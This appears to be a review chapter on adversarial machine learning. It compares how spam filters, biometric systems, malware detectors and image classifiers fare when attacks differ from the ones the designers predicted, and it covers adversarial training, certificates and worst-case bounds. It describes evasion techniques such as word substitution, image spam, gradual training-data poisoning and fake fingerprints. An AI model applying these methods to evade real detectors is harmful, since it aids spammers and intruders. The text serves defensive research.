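The designer may list an attack but underestimate its frequency. With the two-feature filter, this happens when the designer sets π below 0.12 and the spammers disguise everything. The data for better estimates may not exist. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020), on fake fingerprints and similar attacks on biometric sensors, notes that statistics on which attacks are available to which attackers are often missing. It suggests grouping attackers, for example by budget, and assuming that everyone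 in a group can use every attack available to any member.

Even plentiful data can mislead a defender about which attack is more dangerous. In a hypothetical record from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, but only because skilled attackers nearly always chose A. Both skilled and unskilled attackers did better with B. Skilled attackers succeeded in half of their attempts at A and 10 of their 11 attempts at B, while unskilled attackers succeeded in 5% of their attempts at A and 10% at B. If the defender strengthens the protection against A and both groups switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

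The designer may foresee a change but overestimate its cost to attackers, or set too low a limit on how much of it they will make. A filter built to withstand 20 added words may receive spam with 200. The designer of the two-feature filter would have made this mistake by assuming that adding work words cost 2.5 when it cost 1. Correcting the number is easy, but the corrected filter may still fail, as the example shows, because its features may not separate the new spam from legitimate mail.

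An attacker may change properties that the classifier doesn't measure, as spammers did when they moved their text into images. Even a designer who had predicted the new spam's features perfectly might have no usable filter, because legitimate messages may have the same features.

An attacker may also act at the training stage. The two bounds assume a fixed rule, but an attacker who poisons the training data changes the rule itself. Modelling one form of poisoning doesn't cover the others. Huang and colleagues describe a gradual version of their junk-traffic attack on a network monitor that retrains every week. The attacker adds a little more junk traffic each week, so that each version of the monitor accepts most of the junk that will distort the next one. A designer who tested only a single burst of poisoning might wrongly conclude that the monitor would detect poisoning.

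Finally, the attacker may have a different goal from the one in the model. Most of the models so far describe an attacker who wants malicious inputs accepted. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* lists the "red herring" attack, in which the attacker sends junk to set off false alarms. A low miss rate doesn't protect against this attacker, who wants the junk flagged. Other attackers want information, such as the classifier's private training data. Huang and colleagues left such privacy violations out of their first published classification of attacks and added them later.

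An attack can be of several kinds at once. If a designer had modelled only disguised spam, the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes would have differed from that model in both stage and goal.

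## What happened when attacks differed from the predicted ones?

Most of the tests described so far used attacks generated from a model, often the same one used to build the defence. For biometric systems, researchers have also made fakes by hand and compared them with the forecasts, which proved too pessimistic. This is a different mistake from overlooking an attack, and it has its own drawbacks.

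### Real fake fingers and faces

Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, disputed the belief that an impostor has to fake both a fingerprint and a face to get past a system that checks both. A second sensor gives intruders another place to attack. In their tests, false acceptances rose dramatically when an impostor faked either trait. Similarly, about 70% of impostors got in with a perfect fake fingerprint in the 2014 simulation by Biggio and colleagues.

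Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues noted in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that other results on attacks against systems using two biometric traits also assumed the fake traits were perfect copies of the real ones. They called for more thorough tests.

Researchers can test the predictions by making real fakes, as Momin describes in a doctoral thesis from the same research group. To fake a fingerprint, the user presses a finger into a soft material, and the researchers fill the resulting mould with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. To fake a face, they hold a laptop showing the user's photograph in front of the camera. No public dataset contained real fakes of both traits for the same people, so Momin created artificial users by pairing faces with other people's fingers, a common practice in this field.

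One of the systems used a weighted sum of the two scores, and Momin set its threshold to accept 1% of ordinary impostors. On new data it accepted 0.73% of impostors who used no fakes, 2.17% of those who showed a photo of the right face, and 64.91% of those who had a latex copy of the right finger. A fake fingerprint alone could therefore be enough, even if it was imperfect. However, the fingers' owners had cooperated in making the copies, whereas an impostor would normally have to work from a print left on a surface.

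Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, also found that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system that checks several. But they concluded that assuming perfect copies can be too pessimistic and may lead a designer to choose a needlessly conservative system.

### How good the fakes were

By 2016 Biggio and colleagues had enough real fakes to compare them systematically. The scores that fakes received nearly always lay between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users. They described the score of a fake as

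fake score = α · genuine score + (1 − α) · impostor score

with the genuine and impostor scores drawn at random from real data. A perfect copy has an α of 1, and a fake that is no better than the impostor's own finger has an α of 0. Because fakes of the same kind vary in quality, α is itself random and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The designer only has to estimate its average and its spread.

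The known fakes fell into six groups:

| Fakes | Average α | Chance that α exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers: alginate, and silicone from a 2009 collection | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Fingers: gelatin | 0.23 | 12% |
| Fingers: latex, and silicone from a 2011 collection | 0.40 | 36% |
| Faces: personal photos and wearable masks | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photos | 0.78 | 90% |
| Faces: photos on a laptop screen | 0.91 | 99% |

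Even the best fake fingers were far from perfect copies. The photos on a laptop screen came close, but the researchers had used the same pictures as the live test images. An impostor with holiday photos from a social network would be nearer to the 0.38 for personal photos.

Biggio and colleagues report that one way of making fakes gives similar values across different sensors, matching programs and groups of people. A designer can therefore simulate latex fingers on a new system without making any. However, the material alone doesn't determine how strong a fake is, since silicone appears in both the weakest and the strongest group of fingers.

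### Forecasts for fakes nobody had used

They then tested the model on two newer collections that were not used to build it. One contained fake copies of 500 fingers, some made of materials missing from the earlier data, such as Play-Doh. The other contained fake faces of 50 people, including bent photographs, photographs with holes cut for blinking eyes, and videos on a mobile device.

For this test they also designed two new fusion rules. One is a likelihood ratio, and the other is a support vector machine (SVM), a learning program that fits the boundary between the classes directly. For both rules they assumed, as in their earlier example, that half of impostors use no fakes and a quarter fake each trait. They also assumed that the fakes are as good as the strongest known group of each kind.

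The table gives the percentage of impostors accepted when the system rejects 2% of genuine users. The forecasts come from simulating the strongest known fakes. The last column gives the overall rate with actual fakes, in the assumed proportions.

| Rule | Fake finger, forecast | Fake finger, real | Fake face, forecast | Fake face, real | Overall, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two scores | 30.6 | 23.4 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
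| Plain likelihood ratio | 41.8 | 37.8 | 51.8 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| Uniform rule (2011) | 45.9 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Extended rule (2009) | 47.4 | 49.8 | 55.1 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| New likelihood ratio | 35.5 | 31.9 | 43.0 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary SVM | 46.1 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| New SVM | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.1 | 9.3 |

Every forecast for fingers in the table was within eight percentage points of the result, but most forecasts for faces were far too high. The plain likelihood ratio was forecast to accept about half of the impostors with fake faces, but it accepted 3%.

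The new SVM was designed for very good fake faces, but the fakes used in the test were mediocre, and it accepted 19% of them, against 5.5% for the ordinary SVM. The 19% figure is uncertain, because the results had a standard deviation of almost 30 percentage points between runs. Still, a designer following the forecasts would have picked the new SVM, while the product rule, which just multiplies the two scores and contains no model of an attack, had the lowest overall rate with real fakes. The gap between the new SVM and the product rule is small compared with the variation between runs, so the test doesn't prove that the product rule is better. It also gives no reason to think the product rule is worse, unless the designer expects mostly fake fingers.

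Biggio and colleagues also drew bands around their forecasts, and the error curves for the new fakes almost always fell inside them. This is fairly weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because the bands cover fakes of every quality from useless to nearly perfect.

### Why preparing for perfect fakes let in more imperfect ones

The extended rule of Rodrigues and colleagues assumes perfect copies, yet more impostors with real fake fingers got past it than past the plain rule. The formula suggests why. Let a be how many times more common the fingerprint score is among genuine users than among impostors, and b the same for the face score. The plain rule compares the product ab with a threshold. With the proportions used in this test, the extended rule compares

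ab / (1/2 + a/4 + b/4) = 4ab / (2 + a + b)

This quantity is always less than four times the smaller of a and b, so an excellent fingerprint score can no longer make up for a poor face score. The rule is meant to do this, but some genuine users also have poor face scores, for instance because of a bad photo. Since the system is allowed to turn away only 2% of genuine users, the designer has to lower the threshold.

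In an invented example, a genuine user has an excellent fingerprint score (a = 10,000) and a poor face score (b = 0.1), while an impostor has the same face score and a mediocre fake finger (a = 50). The plain rule gives the user 1,000 and the impostor 5, so it can easily admit the user and stop the impostor. The extended rule gives them 0.40 and 0.38, so in practice any threshold low enough to admit the user also admits the impostor. Switching to the extended rule would lose nothing if the fake finger were perfect, because the plain rule would fail too, but with mediocre fakes it gives up the plain rule's useful ability to separate the two people.

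Biggio and colleagues describe the same problem with a simpler rule that uses only the lower of the two scores. To avoid locking out genuine users, its threshold had to be so low that the rule accepted 54% of the impostors with fake fingers and nearly 4% of those with no fakes, even though requiring both traits to match seems the safest choice.

All of this happened in laboratories, but Momin also mentions a case from actual use. In January 2009, news came that a woman had got past the fingerprint check at the Japanese border by putting tape with artificial prints over her own. In every model above, the attacker wants a high score against somebody else's record, but someone who wants to enter a country without permission may want a low score against their own. A designer who knew exactly how good the tape was could still have had the wrong model, because the model assumed a different goal.

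### Spammers who swap words

In spam filtering, the mistake went the other way. Game-theoretic defences forecast an attack from what each change costs the spammer. A common choice, which goes back to Lowd and Meek, adds up the changed features:

cost = sum over i of aᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message the spammer would like to send, x′ᵢ is 1 if it occurs in the altered message, and the weight aᵢ is how much the spammer cares about that word. If the weights for "money" and "cash" are both 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears, while deleting "money" costs only 1. For a spammer, the replacement should cost less than the deletion, because the reader still understands "cash".

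Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, drew attention to such swaps in 2014. They sort the features into classes whose members can stand in for one another, either because they mean the same or because they differ by only a few letters, like "clearance" and "claerance". Their cost function is

cost = sum over i of the smallest aᵢ · |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

where j runs over the words in the same class as i that the spammer has changed. If "cash" has replaced "money", the new value of "cash" equals the old value of "money", the difference is zero, and the swap is free. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs 1.

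As in the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer sends the original message if every alteration that would get past the filter costs more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20 and the spammer has to replace 12 words in a message. Under the older formula, replacing them costs 24, so the designer expects the spammer to give up. If swaps are free, the spammer can replace all 12 words at no cost, and the message gets through. Li and Vorobeychik simulated spammers on emails from the Enron company, allowing swaps between words that differed by at most two letters. The cost of evasion fell significantly, and fell further as the classes of interchangeable words grew.

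The assumption that spammers can swap one word for another without making the message less effective is also a guess. A reader may trust "claerance" less than "clearance", and few words have an exact synonym. But substitution can also defeat detectors outside spam filtering. Li and Vorobeychik point out that several Unix commands can display or copy the same file, so a detector that has learned to look for one of them in malicious scripts will miss the others.

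### Smaller vocabularies are easier to evade

Designers of spam filters usually remove words that do little to distinguish spam from legitimate mail, because a filter with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik tested how removing words affects filters under attack. They trained four kinds of classifier on 3,172 Enron emails at a time, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and had simulated spammers alter the test spam.

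Without an attack, the error rate stopped improving once the filter used a certain number of words, and a designer would normally stop there. Under attack, the best number of words tended to be higher, whichever cost function the spammers followed. When the filter's vocabulary is small, a spammer can more easily find a substitute that the filter doesn't look at. Swaps could raise the error rate even further. In larger tests published later in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), the damage grew when spammers could change three or four letters per word instead of two.

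The simplest remedy they propose is to give the filter one feature for each class of related words. The feature records whether a message contains any word in the class, such as "money" or "cash", so swapping one for another doesn't change it. On the Enron emails, this often did significantly better than the two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter that they tested. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where even an ordinary filter had a fairly low error rate under attack. The drawback of merging words is that the filter can no longer use any difference between them.

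### The earlier games against a different spammer

The second remedy is also a Stackelberg game in which the designer moves first. Each spam message in the training data stands for one spammer and shows what that spammer would ideally send. The designer looks for the filter that makes the fewest errors once each spammer has found the easiest way past it. Listing every possible response would take far too long, so a program starts with a few attacks, finds the best filter against them, works out how the spammers would respond to that filter, adds those responses to the list and repeats. It also groups similar spammers, and about 80 to 100 groups were enough.

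Li and Vorobeychik compared this filter with Brückner and Scheffer's on the Enron emails, Ling-Spam and a collection of web advertisements. The newer filter made far fewer errors than the older ones in every comparison. Brückner and Scheffer's method needs features that can take any value and a penalty function of a particular form. It models a spammer who makes small changes to many word scores, whereas the spammers in the test could only add or remove whole words. They searched for a set of changes with a low penalty by trying messages on the filter.

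The new filter therefore faced exactly the attacker it was built for, and the older ones did not. This makes the comparison a little unfair, but it does show what happens when the forecast is wrong. The older filters were already designed for a rational attacker who knew everything about them, and this didn't protect them against one with different options and costs. Nobody ran the reverse test, with the new filter against Brückner and Scheffer's spammer.

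The game could handle only dozens of features, so by 2018 Li and Vorobeychik had developed a faster method. It trains any classifier, uses a program to alter every malicious input until the classifier accepts it, adds the altered inputs to the training data, and retrains. It repeats this until the program finds nothing new, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. The training data then contain every simulated attacker's best response to the final classifier, so the loss (the error score used in training) on those data is at least as high as the loss under the simulated attack. It is therefore also an upper limit on the lowest loss that any classifier of that kind could achieve against this attacker.

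The guarantee covers only the attacker modelled in the program. Li and Vorobeychik warn that real attackers may find better alterations than an approximate search does, which would void the guarantee. They also tested the method against attackers who behaved differently from the modelled one, and report "considerable robustness" to several such errors. Similarly, Naveiro and colleagues had earlier found that their filter tolerated wrong beliefs about the spammer as long as the list of possible changes was right.

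### Image spam

Spammers had already departed much further from the predicted attacks in the mid-2000s, when they began putting the whole message into a picture. Models of word changes assume that altering the text makes spam less effective, because the text has to sell a product. When the sales pitch is in the picture, the spammer can write anything in the text, or nothing, without weakening it. A limit of 20 changed words may be a sensible forecast for ordinary spam, but it is meaningless for image spam.

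Even so, an unforeseen attack doesn't always get through. A message containing only a picture has neither kind of word that the two-feature filter from the earlier sections checks for. The plain rule accepts it, but the robust rule with π at 0.5 flags it, because its designer expected spammers to disguise the spam word and so treated messages without any familiar words as suspect. The robust rule would have stopped the first image spam by luck, until spammers typed a few work words under the picture.

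Word filters rely on the assumption that they process the same words the recipient reads. Software that reads text in images made this true again for spam sent as pictures, until spammers added noise to the pictures. Spammers lost little by doing so, because people can read letters through a good deal of noise that makes the software fail.

### PDF files that have to keep working

An attacker who writes a malicious PDF has less freedom than a spammer, because the file has to open and do its harm. Many simulated attacks on malware detectors ignore this constraint. They change entries in a list of features without checking whether a working file could produce the new list. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether this simplified model of an attacker is good enough to build a defence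 on.

Researchers retrained several PDF detectors on simplified attacks and then attacked them with real files. One attack used a program that inserts, deletes and replaces parts of a malicious PDF and checks in an isolated environment that each new version still works.

Retraining on simplified attacks was effective preparation for detectors that use a file's content, but it gave only limited protection to detectors that use a file's structure, meaning which objects it contains and how they are nested.

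Tong and colleagues traced the difference to "conserved features", which an attacker can't change individually without destroying the malicious function. A simplified attacker can erase these features, so a detector trained against it learns to rely on them less, even though a real attacker has to leave them in place. When Tong and colleagues prevented the simulated attacker from changing the conserved features, both kinds of retrained detector did significantly better against real files.

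Researchers also tried retraining on attacks made with real files, which should predict attackers' behaviour more accurately. A detector retrained on one such attack was less dependable against other kinds. Retraining on the simplified model of attacks, which allowed many changes that no attacker would make, gave broader protection.

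## Does planning for the worst case remove the need to predict?

The program that produced the simplified attacks for the PDF detectors had a set of changes it could make, and nobody had to estimate how likely each one was. In worst-case design, the designer likewise specifies the set of changes an attacker could make to an input, called the permitted set, and looks for the classifier that does best when the attacker always makes the most damaging change in that set. The designer doesn't need to estimate the distribution of attacks or know what the attacker earns or believes.

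### Deleting the most useful words

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) deal with features that may disappear after training, for example because spammers stop using a word or a camera loses some of its pixels. They assumed only that no input would lose more than K features. They did not treat the deletions as random, because they thought real ones might follow some other pattern.

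Their classifier is a support vector machine that adds up weighted features. Write y = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let a positive score mean spam. The loss on a message is max(0, 1 − y · score), which is zero if the score is on the right side of the boundary by a safe margin and grows as the score moves the wrong way. The most damaging deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer. The designer therefore chooses the weights w that minimise

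½‖w‖² + C · sum over messages of max(0, 1 − y · score + contribution of the K most helpful features)

where the first term discourages large weights and C sets the balance between the two terms.

Planning for the worst case favours filters that spread their weight over many words. Suppose two filters each give a spam message a score of 6, based on three words. The first gives the words weights of 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second gives each a weight of 2. If the spammer deletes the word that lowers the score most, the score falls to 1 with the first filter and 4 with the second.

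The general form of worst-case design is a min-max problem:

min over f of [average over (x, y) of (max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f(x′), y))]

Here f is the classifier and S(x) is the permitted set, which is every version of x that the attacker could send, including x itself. The average is still over collected data, so the designer still assumes stationarity for the original inputs and drops only the probabilities of the attacker's changes.

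Globerson and Roweis trained filters on 50 emails and deleted random words from the test mail. On a public collection, the worst-case filter made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even with no deletions. On one author's mail, it did better until about 20 of the 185 words were deleted, after which both filters were useless. But they chose K using separate emails with the same number of deletions as the test mail, so the designer had seen a sample of the attack. They also didn't compare their filter with one trained on random deletions, the natural alternative.

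### Adversarial training

Much of the later work on worst-case design concerns image classifiers, because changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. The usual permitted set includes any change that alters each pixel by at most ε, such as 4/255 of the brightness range. This is called an L∞ limit. An L1 limit applies to the sum of the sizes of the changes, and an L2 limit to the square root of the sum of their squares.

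Nobody can check every permitted version of a picture, so the designer uses an attack program to approximate the inner maximum. In adversarial training, the following steps are repeated many times:

1. For each picture in a small batch, the program works out which slight change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, and makes it.
2. If the result is outside the permitted set, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted picture. It then goes back to step 1, typically about ten times.
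3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

The result depends on how good the attack program is. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits under L1, L2 and L∞ changes. The network learned to make the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, uninformative. It therefore seemed to resist attack programs that follow the gradient, but attacks that didn't use the gradient brought accuracy down to 52%.

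### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence replaces the attack program with a proof. For a particular input, a certificate guarantees that no change in the permitted set will alter the classifier's decision. With a filter that adds up word weights, the proof takes one line. If each feature can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

If the absolute values of the weights add up to 50 and ε is 0.1, the score can move by at most 5. A message with a score of 7 is therefore certified as spam, but one with a score of 3 is not certified, though its label may still be safe from the attack.

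The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, which no test can establish. But it guarantees only that the decision will stay the same, and the decision may have been wrong to begin with. The calculation is much harder for neural networks, and Tramèr and Boneh note that the provable accuracy is much lower than the accuracy adversarial training achieves in tests.

### The permitted set is also a prediction

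A certificate for changes of 4/255 per pixel doesn't apply to a picture rotated by ten degrees. The attacker in Globerson and Roweis's model can delete words but not add any, so the set of permitted changes excludes the good-word attacks of Lowd and Meek. In practice, leaving a change out of the set has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Making the set larger doesn't solve the problem. In the two-feature example, suppose the set includes both disguising the spam word and adding work words. Spammers can then make every message contain only work words, as 76% of legitimate mail does. No filter has a worst-case average error below 50%, which a designer can get by accepting every message. To get a usable filter, the designer has to exclude some changes, which amounts to predicting that attackers won't make them.

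*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens when attackers make changes that the defender excluded. The researchers trained 48 networks on photographs in 100 classes and tested them against six attacks that the main defences had not been trained on, including artificial fog, snow and slight warping. A score of 100 roughly means that a network did as well as one trained against that attack.

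| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L∞ changes | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit of 4 brightness steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against attacks the network hadn't been trained on. But as the L∞ limit rose from 4 to 32, the network got better at resisting the attack it was trained on and worse at resisting the others. A designer who tested only L∞ changes would have chosen the wrong network. Training on two kinds of change at once took twice the computing power and barely helped.

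Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023, under the same title, with eighteen new attacks. Eight attacks make up the main test, which uses the full 1,000-class version of the photo collection. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 76.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 1.6% on average under the eight attacks. L∞ training raised average accuracy under attack to 10.0% and L2 training raised it to 13.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 55%.

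A newer and larger network with no adversarial training scored 19.2% under the eight attacks, although L∞ changes reduced its accuracy to zero. The networks also differ in size, design and training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the training method. A large network with L∞ training scored 25.8%, close to the best result of about 27%. Robustness to small noise and robustness to other changes are correlated, but a network can have one with very little of the other.

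Even this benchmark contains only attacks that somebody thought of. Once it is public, designers can prepare for those attacks, so Kang and colleagues asked designers not to train on them.

### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh explain why preparing for one kind of change can make a classifier more vulnerable to another. They imagine inputs with one strong feature, which usually indicates the right class by a wide margin, and many weak ones, each of which indicates it only slightly. An attacker who adds a little noise to every feature can reverse the weak ones but not the strong one, so a classifier can resist this attack by relying on the strong feature. That leaves it vulnerable to a large change to that one feature, which it could have resisted by relying on the sum of the weak ones instead. They prove that in this setting no classifier's average error over the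 two attacks can be below 50%.

Results on real pictures are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on L∞ changes was right 71.0% of the time under those changes. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ change and a small rotation and shift of the picture. Training on the worse of the two for each picture raised accuracy against this attacker to 65.7%.

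Tramèr and Boneh then combined a weaker version of the noise with a smaller rotation in the same picture. The designer had allowed for each kind of change, but not for both at once. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and in a similar test on handwritten digits it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines the different kinds of noise into a single, potentially stronger attack program for training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested another method of this type on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark and report that accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 21.4% to 51.1%. The real gain may be much smaller, since their paper elsewhere gives 45.8% for training on L2 changes alone.

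### Unforeseen changes in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers report the same problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) finds that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks it didn't include. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews new loss functions, larger networks, combinations of networks and training on several attacks, and describes the gains from all of them as limited. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's resistance to swapped words may not extend to paraphrases.

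According to *TaFD* (2026), part of the difficulty is that training against small noise conflicts with training against visible but plausible changes, such as altered colours or shapes. This conflict doesn't always occur. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face recognition systems on visible changes, and adding L∞ training did no harm against at least one attack of that type.

Some newer defences do much better within a narrow range. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tries to remove an attacker's changes from a picture before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, its best version was right 65.1% of the time under L1 changes and 73.6% under L2 changes, neither of which it had been prepared for. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector of altered pictures on two attack programs, and the detector was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four others. But an unfamiliar form of noise, or a new program for producing it, is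 a much smaller change than the switch from text to pictures was for spam filters that counted words.

Researchers still rely heavily on the same permitted set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines 21 robust image classifiers. Four were trained on L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and the other 17 came from a leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under those changes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines an attack as an altered input within a fixed distance of the original.

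### Bounding the loss under an unseen attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when training on one permitted set, S, also protects against a larger one, T, that the designer doesn't know. They divide the network into a part h that extracts features and a part that classifies them. The variation V(h, T) measures how much an attacker can move the features. For each input, take the two versions in T whose features are furthest apart, and average that distance over all inputs. Then

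loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

where ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the classifying part can change. The inequality holds because T contains S. The most damaging versions of an input under S and under T both belong to T, so their features can't be further apart than the largest distance in T.

The designer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T, but can compute V(h, S). Dai and colleagues therefore need an "expansion function", a rule that bounds the variation under T given the variation under S. They prove that one exists for linear feature extractors when S and T consist of noise bounded in norms such as L1, L2 and L∞, provided the extractor is roughly as sensitive in its least sensitive direction as in its most sensitive one. If the output of such an extractor changes little under one of these kinds of noise, it can't change greatly under another.

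Without such a condition, an expansion function may not exist. Suppose a spam filter has features for words and for attached pictures, and S contains only changes to words. The filter's output can stay the same under every change in S, but this doesn't limit how much the output can change when the pictures do.

The bound suggests adding a penalty for variation under S to the training loss. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 changes up to 0.5. From the third row down, the attacker can also use the L2 changes from training.

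| Changes in the test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| Same as in training | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| L2, limit twice as large | 34.7% | 40.7% |
| Altered colours | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Slight warping | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Whichever attack works, including larger L∞ changes | 0.3% | 11.8% |

The unforeseen colour changes did almost no extra damage, while the warping did severe damage, and the designer couldn't have predicted this difference from the size of the training limit. The penalty helped a great deal against warping, but an attacker with a free choice of these changes still succeeded on nearly nine pictures in ten.

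Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose and that it is unclear whether neural networks have expansion functions in general. Measurements on several hundred trained networks suggested a simple expansion function for L2 and L∞ changes. The 2025 paper gives a bound that doesn't require T to contain S. It adds up how far each of the two attacks can move the network's outputs, but the designer still can't compute how far the unseen attack can move them.

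### Computing the risk for an attack the designer names

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for the risk from a set of attacks that the designer names. In its main example, a program predicts a band in which a number should fall. The designer trains the program on altered copies of each data point, then names a set A of changes an attacker might make, which may be quite different from the changes used in training. The risk is the probability that some change in A would put a new data point outside the band.

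To estimate it, the designer counts the training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

- Some change in A would put the point outside the band.
- One of the copies used in training lies exactly on the edge of the band.
- One of those copies lies outside the band.

The first condition measures errors on the training data. The others correct for the program's fit to those data. If k of the N points meet a condition, the risk is close to k/N when N is large, and Campi and colleagues give exact limits for any N. Estimating the risk this way requires no separate test data or knowledge of the distribution that the data come from.

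In an artificial example with 500 points, one predictor was trained on unaltered data and another on slightly altered copies. Under the named attack, the first predictor's count was 24, which puts its risk between 1.6% and 11%. The second's count was 7, which puts its risk below 5.5%. Both limits hold with 99.99% confidence. The second predictor's band was 13% wider, so its predictions were less precise. If the training changes go beyond A, the method gives only an upper limit.

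The guarantee requires the training points to be independent draws from one distribution, and new points to come from the same distribution before the attacker alters them. It also requires that the numbers to be predicted don't concentrate at particular values. The theory also covers a family of related learning methods. Checking the first condition can be difficult for complicated predictors, because the designer must know whether any of infinitely many changes would work.

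A designer can repeat the calculation for many sets to find out how large an attack a predictor can withstand, but each answer covers only the set the designer named. The 2022 bound of Dai and colleagues applies to attacks nobody has named, but the designer can't calculate a number from it without an expansion function.

### How worst-case design compares with probabilities

The table compares four filters on the two-feature example by the average of each filter's two error rates. The first worst-case filter is the one the designer committed to in the Stackelberg example. It flags messages with neither kind of word and messages with only the spam word.

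| What spammers do | Plain rule | Mixture, π = 0.5 | Worst case, disguising permitted | Worst case, disguising and adding permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 7.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 50% |
| Disguise the spam word | 52.5% | 17% | 15% | 50% |
| Disguise it and add work words | 52.5% | 62% | 60% | 50% |

Worst-case design needs less knowledge, because the designer only has to say which changes are possible. With the mixture, a designer who was sure that all spam would be disguised got a filter that missed 91% of old spam. The worst-case filter for disguising misses 10% of spam whether spammers disguise all, some or none of their messages. It therefore suits cases where attackers look at the filter before deciding what to do. However, the designer still has to choose a limit such as K or ε, and the best value may not be the obvious one. In one of Globerson and Roweis's tests, which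 deleted 50 random pixels from each picture of a digit, the best K was 25.

This protection usually reduces accuracy more when attacks are mild or rare. If spammers disguise half their spam, the mixture's average error is 14.75%, slightly below the worst-case filter's 15%, and with no disguises the gap is wider. Image classifiers can lose much more accuracy, as the fall from 76.1% to about 55% on unaltered pictures shows. But Globerson and Roweis's filter did better than the ordinary one even on unaltered mail, so the loss isn't inevitable. With so few training emails, spreading the weights probably also kept their filter from learning chance patterns.

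Neither approach has a general advantage when its assumption is wrong. If the forecast is slightly off, the total variation bound limits the damage to a probabilistic filter. The damage to a worst-case filter is similarly limited. If 5% of spammers make changes outside the permitted set, its miss rate can rise at most five percentage points above the guaranteed level. If all of them do, it can miss all spam, as the filter whose permitted set contains only disguising does in the last row of the table.

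## How can a classifier be protected against attacks nobody predicted?

Since probability models and permitted sets both leave some attacks out, a designer can try anomaly detection instead. The designer models only legitimate inputs, and the classifier rejects any input that differs too much from them.

### Rejecting what looks unfamiliar

In its simplest form, an anomaly detector rejects an input x if

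P(x | legit) < t

The designer sets the threshold t by deciding what share of legitimate inputs the detector may reject. The formula doesn't include malicious inputs. The mixture rule with a uniform attack distribution becomes a test of this kind when π is 1.

In the two-feature example, a detector with t set to 0.2 makes the same decisions as the robust rule, without anyone having to predict the disguise. Spam that contains only work words still gets through, because any threshold high enough to stop it would stop all mail. Anomaly detection helps against attacks that look strange, but an attacker trying to get past a filter has good reason to make the attack look ordinary.

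P(x | legit) is hard to estimate when x contains thousands of words or pixels. The naive assumption that features are independent works very badly for pictures, because neighbouring pixels are nearly always related. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced this assumption with a neural network and called the result a "deep Bayes" classifier. Their model assumes that each picture results from its class and a short list of hidden numbers (64 for handwritten digits), which might capture features such as the slant of the writing. To classify a new picture x, a program estimates p(x, y), the probability of x occurring together with label y, for every label and picks the label with the highest value.

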